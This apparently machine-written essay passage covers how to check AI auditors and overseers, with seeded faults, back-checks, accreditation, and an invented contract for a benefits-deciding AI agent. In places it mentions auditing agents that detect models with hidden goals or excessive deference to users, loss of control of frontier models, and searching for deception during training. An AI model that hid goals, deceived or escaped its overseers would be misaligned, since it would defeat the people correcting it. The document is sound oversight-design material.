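Repeating recorded tests shows whether the laboratory ran them. If it invented 5 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one invented run. Repeating those 60 could take a day or two. Finding out what the laboratory missed requires a new search, which costs about as much per day as the original. Repeating a tenth of the $200,000 test would cost around $20,000.

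The New York State Comptroller used two kinds of check in its review of the city's hiring law. It back-checked audits that the city had already reviewed and found potential violations that the city had missed. According to DLA Piper, it also made test calls to the city's hotline, which worked like seeded faults because the Comptroller knew how many calls it had made.

AI systems are harder to back-check than paperwork because they may not give the same answer twice. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a study of the software researchers use to score AI agents, found that identical reruns changed whether the answer was correct for 8 per cent of one model's questions, even at the setting meant to make answers as repeatable as possible. At that rate, about five of the hospital's 60 repeated tests would disagree with the original even if the laboratory had done nothing wrong.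 The back-checker should therefore run each disputed case several times, and the contract should state how much disagreement is acceptable.

A person should read at least part of the back-check sample, because a back-checker who uses the laboratory's scoring software will repeat its mistakes. In the same study, Meta's Llama model left out the expected answer line in 25 of 840 attempts at a chemistry task, so the software found no answer. In 17 of those attempts, the model had given the correct value in an ordinary sentence. Other software couldn't register one kind of behaviour, which made up between 10 and 85 per cent of the fault events that the researchers could classify.

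### Comparing reports with later incidents

The check that takes the least work is to keep every report and reread it after an incident. The hospital checks whether the fault was already present in the version the laboratory tested, whether it was within the agreed scope and whether an agreed attack would have exposed it. This may take a few days of staff time per incident.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes an extreme case in which auditors certified in 2012 that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbade. The managers could have unlocked the doors for the audit, but the auditors could probably have seen the bars.

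Most mistakes by overseers never come to light so clearly. Suppose Laboratory A misses one serious fault in a year and Laboratory B misses four, and each missed fault has a 25 per cent chance of causing an incident that somebody traces to it. Laboratory A then has a 75 per cent chance of a clean record, and Laboratory B a 32 per cent chance. After a year, the hospital could easily see no difference between them, or see an incident traced only to the better laboratory.

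The comparison also depends on who reports problems. Raji and colleagues cite research in which complaints about nursing homes predicted their next inspection results, so even informal reports can be useful. But another study they cite found that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods in American cities were less likely to complain about the condition of their streets. A laboratory could appear reliable because the hospital using the system discourages its nurses from reporting errors. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for outsiders to report harm from AI, which would give auditors a larger record to learn from.

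### Asking two overseers the same question

If two laboratories examine the same system independently, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose Laboratory A finds 12 faults, Laboratory B finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Laboratory A found 6 of B's 10, which suggests that it detects about 60 per cent of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60 per cent of the total, the total would be about 20. Together the laboratories found 16 different faults, so about four would remain undetected.

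The estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that one laboratory's success doesn't affect the other's. If a system had ten obvious faults and ten obscure ones, and both laboratories found only the obvious ten, the estimated number of remaining faults would be zero. A second full test also doubles the cost.

The buyer should choose laboratories with different methods, because different methods can find different behaviours. When Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent could read summaries from Petri, another automated auditing tool, it did slightly worse overall but found different behaviours. It identified models that deferred too readily to users in 41 of 64 investigations with Petri, compared with 17 without it. It identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations with Petri, compared with 60 without it.

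Even a skilled overseer can leave out an important question. For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested facial recognition software without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it began measuring them only after an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to the problem. It then found that misidentification was up to 100 times more common for Asian and African American people than for white men. Repeating the institute's original tests would not have revealed this difference, because those tests did not compare groups.

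### How much auditors differ

Short and colleagues show that an audit's result can depend on who carries it out. They studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all done by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared different teams' audits of the same factory, and the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so differences between teams' results are unlikely to be due to some teams getting worse factories.

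| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken seven more training courses | About one more |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the customer | 8% fewer (5.9 instead of 6.5) |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |

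Teams with longer-serving auditors also reported more violations, but each extra year added less than the last. The researchers found no clear effect from having an auditor with a graduate degree.

The teams can't all have been right, and a reader who saw only one report couldn't have told how much of it depended on the team. The longer reports may not have been more accurate, since nobody knows how many violations the factories had. Inexperienced inspectors sometimes report every trivial breach because they can't yet judge which ones are dangerous.

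The effects are fairly small, and some are easy for a buyer to act on. Managers at auditing companies told the researchers that very few clients tried to influence the choice of team members. The hospital can ask for the names and training of the people who will test its system, and for their own results on seeded faults. It can also replace one team member at each test, which brings a fresh view without losing everything the team has learned. Raji and colleagues describe the evidence on rotation as mixed, but one study of financial audits found that companies corrected their past accounts more often in the two years after a new partner took over the audit.

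### When a second opinion is worth its price

A second opinion can pay for itself by catching a fault before it does damage. Suppose the first laboratory has given the hospital's system a clean report, but the hospital knows from the rates in the opening example that there is still a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, which would cost $2 million. A second laboratory charges $100,000 and would find 60 per cent of the faults that the first missed.

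The second laboratory would save the hospital $120,000 on average (10 per cent × 60 per cent × $2 million). It would also raise a false alarm on 10 per cent of sound systems. If each false alarm cost $50,000 in delay, the average saving would fall by $4,500 to $115,500, still above the fee. But if the first laboratory detected 90 per cent of faults, the chance of a remaining fault would fall from 10 to 2.7 per cent, and the second laboratory would save about $32,000 before the cost of false alarms. A second opinion is most valuable when the first laboratory is weak or its quality is unknown.

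The prospect of a check may also make the first laboratory work harder. *Clause for Concern*, a 2025 study of contracts by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, analyses a buyer who can pay for a second look at a worker's output. In its simplest example, good work is worth 2 to the buyer and costs the worker 1, bad work is worth nothing and costs nothing, and the buyer can't tell them apart without a check that costs 1. The two would gain 1 between them if the buyer could trust the worker. Otherwise, the buyer has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the check, which uses up the whole benefit.

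A thorough test might be worth $200,000 to the hospital and cost the laboratory $100,000 in effort. If finding out whether the laboratory had been thorough cost another $100,000, the hospital would gain nothing. If a back-check could establish this for $40,000, the hospital would gain $60,000.

Checking at random can cost less than checking every time. In another of Garbuz and colleagues' examples, the buyer gets a free but unreliable first signal, such as whether a computer program runs at all, and can pay for a closer look. Always checking after a good first signal brings the total cost to 6.6, with 6 going to the worker and 0.6 to checks. Checking 62.5 per cent of the time lowers the total to 6.375, a saving of only 3 per cent. The researchers' computer experiments suggest that there may be no saving when the worker has just two options, such as careful and careless work.

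The 6.375 figure assumes that the worker never earns more after a check than without one. Without that rule, the buyer could keep making checks rarer and the reward for passing them larger. A $10,000 bonus on half of all jobs and a $5 million bonus on one job in a thousand both average $5,000 per job, but the second needs far fewer checks. If the buyer took this far enough, the worker would almost never get paid, and the buyer couldn't afford the bonus if it came due.

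The hospital can avoid this by promising the full fee for unchecked work and allowing a check only to reduce it, as a clawback does. It also has to make the threat of a check believable, because once a good-looking report arrives, the hospital may be tempted to skip the check and save the $40,000. It could remove the temptation by paying for a fixed number of checks in advance and having someone else choose at random which reports to check.

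### Accreditation and withdrawing a licence

If 20 hospitals each spent $87,000 on seeded faults for the same laboratory, they would spend $1.74 million to learn roughly the same thing. An accreditation body could run the test once and publish the result. It would need new faults each year, because laboratories would recognize the old ones, but the test would still cost a small fraction of that total.

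Accreditation can also require much less than this. California will list auditors on a register without measuring how many faults they find. NASA lets trained and certified inspectors look for conservatively large flaws without testing each inspector's detection rate, because decades of measurement lead it to expect that most inspectors will find at least 90 per cent of such flaws. Nobody has comparable data on trained AI evaluators, so a certificate based on training alone would be little evidence that an evaluator finds faults reliably.

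Raji and colleagues surveyed audit systems in fields from organic food to corporate accounts, and found accreditation in every third-party system where the audited company chose and paid the auditor. Accreditation didn't remove that conflict of interest, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. Regular inspection of the auditors may do more. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after Enron's collapse to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite research in which auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. But the second group mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences between countries may explain part of the gap.

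Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. They also propose several tiers of certificate, with endorsements for specialities.

Revoking a licence protects future buyers from a bad overseer and gives the others a reason to be careful. But the body could remove a good laboratory by mistake. Suppose it gives each laboratory 30 planted faults a year and requires it to find at least 27. A laboratory that detects 90 per cent of faults on average would have a 35 per cent chance of failing each year. The body could instead order more back-checks when a laboratory finds fewer than 27, and suspend it only when it finds fewer than 22. The same laboratory would then have about a 0.2 per cent chance of suspension each year, while one that detects 60 per cent of faults would have a 91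 per cent chance.

A harder problem is that a suspended laboratory's clients may have nowhere else to go. Suppose only three laboratories can test for biological misuse, and each runs ten tests a year but could run twelve. If one loses its licence, the other two can take on only four of its ten tests, and the remaining six models must wait or go untested. A laboratory that finds only half of the faults may still be better than none, so officials will hesitate to suspend it, and the laboratory will know this. Hadfield and Clark's plan to license several regulators and cap their market shares would help only if there were enough competent regulators.

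If the body endorsed laboratories separately for each speciality, it could suspend a laboratory's biological testing while letting it continue testing for cyberattacks. The body could also let the laboratory finish its current contracts under an outside supervisor, with every clean report back-checked at the laboratory's expense. Publishing detection rates would give customers a reason to leave a weak laboratory before officials acted. But customers need another laboratory to move to, so the body may have to pay a fourth laboratory to train staff and keep them available before it can credibly threaten to close one of the first three.

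## Combining outcomes and practices in one contract

Even a reliable overseer checks only what its contract covers, so the buyer has to decide where the contract should rely on measured outcomes and where it should require practices.

### A rule for choosing

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, make the choice depend on two things: how much it costs to measure the result, and how similar the regulated firms are, both to each other and over time. They wrote about governments, but their analysis gives any buyer a workable rule:

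- If the buyer can measure the outcome accurately, affordably and soon enough to act, it should rely on the outcome and let the firm find the cheapest way to achieve it.
- If it can't, but people know which steps work and firms are alike enough for the same steps to suit them all, it should prescribe the steps.
- If neither condition holds, it should make each firm write its own plan, have someone competent review the plan, and check that the firm follows it.

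When results arrive too late, a buyer should rely mainly on required practices, but it can also set limits on measured outcomes. For example, a laboratory can measure the bacteria in meat, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results come back. In the 1990s the US government therefore required meat plants to plan against contamination, and it also set limits on Salmonella and E. coli.

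Plans are the last resort because they are hard to judge. Under the planning rule for meat and poultry, the government inspectors already at every plant could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. When officials examined 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations at 44, and at 42 of those the plant's analysis of its hazards was incomplete. The two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans. A buyer who relies on a plan therefore has to pay for someone who can judge it. Salmonella in the meat and poultry that the government sampled did fall by about 10 to 60 per cent after the rule, depending on the product, although other changes may have contributed.

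### Six AI risks

| Risk | Can the buyer measure the outcome in time? | Are effective steps known, and are firms alike? | Rely mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors in a benefits system | Yes, from a monthly sample | No | Measured outcome |
| Discrimination by hiring software | Yes, if enough people apply | No | Measured outcome |
| A chatbot answers a request for self-harm instructions | Only partly | Yes, for the reply | Prescribed step |
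| Theft of a model's parameters | No | Yes, for basic security | Prescribed steps |
| Help with making a biological weapon | No | No | Reviewed plan |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | No | No | Reviewed plan |

Benefit errors are common, and a trained caseworker can recognise one by deciding the claim again. The agency doesn't need to know how the AI system works.

Hiring software also produces countable results, such as the impact ratios in New York City's audits. Banning the use of race as a variable may achieve little because, as *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) points out, a model can still learn to discriminate from related information such as postal codes. An employer that hires ten people a year has too few results to measure, so it would need to rely on figures from other users of the same software.

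It is difficult to establish whether a chatbot contributed to someone's self-harm, and the answer comes too late for that person. But when a user asks for self-harm instructions, a widely accepted reply is to give details of a crisis line. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a rule could require this reply.

A thief who copies a model's parameters will try to hide the theft, so a year without a known theft proves little. Because all developers store parameters as computer files, the same basic precautions suit most developers: limiting access to a few people, recording every copy, and requiring a second person's approval for large transfers. Nobody can list steps that would reliably stop a hostile government, so the largest developers also need a plan for that threat.

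Cases of an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon are too rare for counting them to be a useful measure, and the harm is too serious to wait for one to happen. Safeguards differ between developers, and attackers keep finding ways around them. The plan should require at least one specific step: a test by outside specialists before release.

Loss of control means that a model acts against the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Nobody can sample such events, and nobody has shown which safeguards would prevent them in future models. The table lists a reviewed plan for this risk only because the other options are ruled out, so its place there isn't evidence that it would work.

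Coglianese and Crum go further and recommend plans as the main approach to AI in general, because its uses are varied and change quickly. They accept performance tests for systems with a narrow purpose, such as AI-assisted brakes. An AI agent that decides benefit claims also has a narrow purpose, so a contract for it can rely heavily on outcomes.

### A precedent in food aid

The United States already measures errors in its largest food aid programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the federal government re-examines roughly half of them, according to FOX 9's *SNAP*. The Department of Agriculture reported a national error rate of 10.62 per cent for the 2025 fiscal year, above the 6 per cent threshold (USDA 2026). Grocery Dive reports that states above the threshold will have to pay at least 5 per cent of benefit costs from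 October 2027.

A mistake made in October 2024 can therefore affect what a state pays three years later. An AI agent might have changed dozens of times by then. The invented contract below keeps SNAP's sampling and re-examination but requires action on the results every month.

### The contract

A public agency uses an AI agent to decide 100,000 benefit claims a month. A vendor supplies the agent, which runs on a model the vendor rents from a developer. All the figures are invented.

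> 1. **Parties.** The agency selects and pays the overseer, which does no other business with the vendor. The vendor also signs this contract and accepts its duties under it.
> 2. **Harmful errors.** A decision is a harmful error if it refuses an eligible claimant or pays at least $50 a month too much or too little. The vendor keeps harmful errors at or below 1 in 100 decisions.
> 3. **Monthly sample.** The overseer draws 2,000 decided claims at random each month. A reviewer decides each one again without seeing the agent's decision. The overseer reports within five business days of the month's end. Thirty or more harmful errors trigger an alarm. The overseer also reports any single cause of three or more errors.
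> 4. **Updates.** The vendor gives ten business days' notice of any change to the model, its instructions or the software around it. The overseer first runs the new version on 2,000 past claims with known answers, 200 from each of the ten groups of claimants in Schedule A, and spends two days on tests of its own choice. The agency rejects the version if any group has seven or more harmful errors. It uses no version without the overseer's signed results, and keeps the previous version ready.
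> 5. **Records.** The vendor copies every log, including logs of tests, to the agency's own storage as the agent creates it. Each log shows the version, the documents the agent read and the steps it took. The overseer may read all logs and claim files from the past 24 months.
> 6. **Staff.** Two named engineers at the vendor and the agency's head of casework answer the overseer's questions within two business days. Any caseworker may contact the overseer without asking a manager.
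> 7. **Suspension.** After an alarm, a report of a common cause under clause 3, or two business days without logs, the overseer may suspend automatic decisions on the affected claims for up to five business days. Caseworkers then approve each decision. The suspension continues until the agency's benefits director decides whether to extend it.
> 8. **Fee.** The agency pays $80,000 for each monthly sample and $25,000 for each update test, whatever the results. It pays nothing for a test that the overseer did not run, even if later samples are clean.
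> 9. **Held-back payment.** A neutral third party holds 25 per cent of each payment until the end of the year. The overseer receives this money if it found at least 75 per cent of the errors confirmed in the back-checked claims. The overseer loses all the money if it reported a test that it did not run.
> 10. **Back-checks.** A second organisation, which may not bid for the overseer's work, re-examines 10 per cent of each monthly sample and reruns 10 per cent of each update test. It chooses the cases at random after the overseer has reported.
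> 11. **Refusal.** If the vendor withholds logs for ten business days, it loses its fee for that month and the agency may end its contract.

### What the sample can detect

The monthly sample is mainly for detecting a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 per cent, which would mean 1,000 more harmful errors a month. A larger sample is less likely to miss this. The figures in the table apply if reviewers recognise every error and each alarm is set so that false alarms are rare.

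| Claims reviewed | Errors that trigger the alarm | Chance of a false alarm at a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 2% rate | Cost a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 3% | 46% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 3% | 22% | $40,000 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 2% | 4% | $80,000 |

With 2,000 claims, the chance of missing the doubled rate two months in a row is about 1 in 575. A vendor that just meets the limit still has a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, so clause 7 allows the overseer to suspend decisions but doesn't require it to. State officials have a similar concern about SNAP, and their association, APHSA, warns in its *Special Statement* (2026) that error rates can fluctuate significantly.

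If reviewers recognise only 90 per cent of the errors in the sample, the chance of missing a doubled error rate rises from 4 to 14 per cent. Back-checks can help correct the count. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that the federal government calculates the SNAP error rate by combining the states' reviews with its own. Similarly, if back-checks show that the overseer catches 80 per cent of errors, the 24 it reports in a month suggest that the sample contains about 30, which is enough to trigger an alarm.

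The sample size needed depends on the error rate and hardly at all on the number of claims, so a sample of 2,000 would work almost as well for an agency with a million claims a month. Federal rules on eCFR likewise set the same re-examination target of 400 cases for every state with a monthly caseload of 31,489 or more.

### What the contract costs

Each review takes 40 minutes at $60 an hour, or $40. If the vendor updates the agent six times a year, the annual cost is:

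| Item | Calculation | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly samples | 2,000 × $40 × 12 | $960,000 |
| Update tests | 6 × $25,000 | $150,000 |
| Back-checks of claims | 200 × $40 × 12 | $96,000 |
| Reruns of update tests | 6 × $2,500 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $1,221,000 |

This comes to about $1.02 per claim. The overseer's share is $1.11 million, of which the third party holds $277,500.

The held-back payment has to exceed what the overseer could save by being careless. Suppose a careful review costs the overseer $30 and finds 90 per cent of errors, while a hurried one costs $20 and finds half. Hurrying saves $240,000 a year. The back-checked claims contain about 24 errors a year, and the chance of finding too few of them to collect the payment is less than 1 per cent for a careful overseer and 99 per cent for a hurried one. Holding back 25 per cent makes hurrying unprofitable, but 20 per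 cent, or $222,000, would be too little.

The agency has to wait a year for this judgement because the 200 claims back-checked each month contain only about two errors. Re-examining half of the sample, as in SNAP, would find about ten errors a month but would cost $480,000 a year instead of $96,000.

### An update harms a small group

In March, the vendor updates the agent, and the new version treats a seasonal worker's best month as normal income. About 2,000 seasonal workers claim each month. The error rate on their claims rises from 1 to 20 per cent, or 400 wrong decisions a month.

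The overall error rate rises only to 1.38 per cent, so the monthly sample has about a 35 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. But if seasonal workers are one of the ten listed groups, the update test in clause 4 should find about 40 errors in their 200 past claims. That is far above the limit, so the agency would reject the version before anyone received a wrong decision.

If seasonal workers are not on the list, the agency puts the new version into use. The first monthly sample should then contain about eight errors with the same cause, and there is a 99 per cent chance that it contains at least three, the number that clause 3 requires the overseer to report. The overseer can suspend automatic decisions for seasonal workers alone. If a caseworker needs six minutes to approve each of these decisions, approving them takes ten hours of work a day.

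The contract fails if the group is both unlisted and much smaller. With 200 claimants a month and the same 20 per cent error rate, each month's sample has only a 5 per cent chance of containing three of their errors. The fault then has a 56 per cent chance of going unreported for a year, by which time 480 decisions would have been wrong. Doubling the sample would raise the monthly chance of a report to 22 per cent but cost another $960,000 a year. Sending the overseer every successful appeal would be cheaper, but people who struggle with the forms may also be the least likely to appeal.

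### The overseer skips a test

In June, the overseer is short of staff and copies the previous version's test results into a new report. It signs the report, and the agency puts the update into use. The next monthly sample contains 18 harmful errors, well below the alarm threshold.

Clause 5 requires logs of tests as well as real claims, so the fraud leaves a gap in the records. The agency's storage has no logs from the new version before its release. The agency returns to the previous version until someone runs the test. Under clauses 8 and 9, the overseer loses the $25,000 fee and the whole held-back payment.

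The clean sample does not show that the test was unnecessary, because the March update would also have left the count below 30 about 65 per cent of the time. If the agency accepted a clean sample as an excuse, the overseer could skip any test and hope for a clean month.

Clause 5 helps only if someone at the agency compares the logs with the reports. That person can confirm that a test took place but may not know whether the ten groups are still the right ones, much as the meat inspectors could not judge the plans they were enforcing. The agency may also waive a penalty because replacing the overseer would take months, and no clause can stop the parties from agreeing to this.

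### The vendor refuses access to the logs

In September, the vendor stops sending logs, saying they reveal the developer's confidential information. The agency notices the next day because no new logs have arrived in its storage. After two business days the overseer may suspend automatic decisions, and after ten the vendor loses a month's fee.

The monthly sample continues, because reviewers need only the claim files, which the agency holds. The agency can still measure how often the agent is wrong. But it can't trace the causes of the errors or confirm which version made each decision, so it can't tell whether the vendor has installed an untested update.

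The missing logs concern every claim, so a suspension would have to cover all of them, about 5,000 a day. At six minutes each, approving them would take 67 caseworkers. If the agency had only 20 to spare, 17,500 claims would be waiting after five days. The vendor knows this too, so the suspension clause could not put much pressure on it until the agency had trained reserve staff. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

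The vendor may also be unable to hand over some of the records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer, the firms that adapt the model and the organisations that use it each know only part of an AI system's risks, and how commercial secrecy can stop them from sharing what they know. Before signing, the agency should check that the vendor's agreement with the developer allows the vendor to meet its obligations under clauses 4 and 5.

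### If the system is a frontier model in training

A frontier model in training does not produce a monthly batch of decisions for reviewers to repeat, and by the 3/n rule, no feasible number of clean tests could show that a catastrophe is sufficiently unlikely. The contract would therefore have to rely on a reviewed plan, and most of its clauses would change.

| Clause | Benefits agent | Frontier model in training |
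|---|---|---|
| Main standard | At most 1 harmful error in 100 | A plan that lists dangerous abilities and behaviours, the tests for each, and the results that would pause training |
| Timing of tests | Before each update | At checkpoints agreed before training starts, and after any unexpected jump in ability |
| Records | Claim files and logs | Training data, rewards, checkpoints, and activity that the developer's monitors did not flag |
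| Suspension | Caseworkers take over | Training stops, and a public body decides whether it may resume |
| Held-back payment | Depends on errors that back-checks confirm | Depends on finding seeded faults and completing the agreed tests |

Because an honest report may cost the developer money, someone else should select the overseer and appoint the experts who review the plan.

The developer also has a reason to leave dangers out of the plan. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, planning gives a firm a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that earns it $1 million. It also gives a 10 per cent chance of finding a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator will force the firm to make at a cost of $2 million. The firm loses $100,000 on average, even before paying for the planning, so it prefers not to plan. Similarly, a search for deception during training could reveal a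 fault that delays a profitable model by months. The overseer therefore needs the right to add dangers to the plan and to run its own tests for them, with computing power reserved for those tests by the time training begins.
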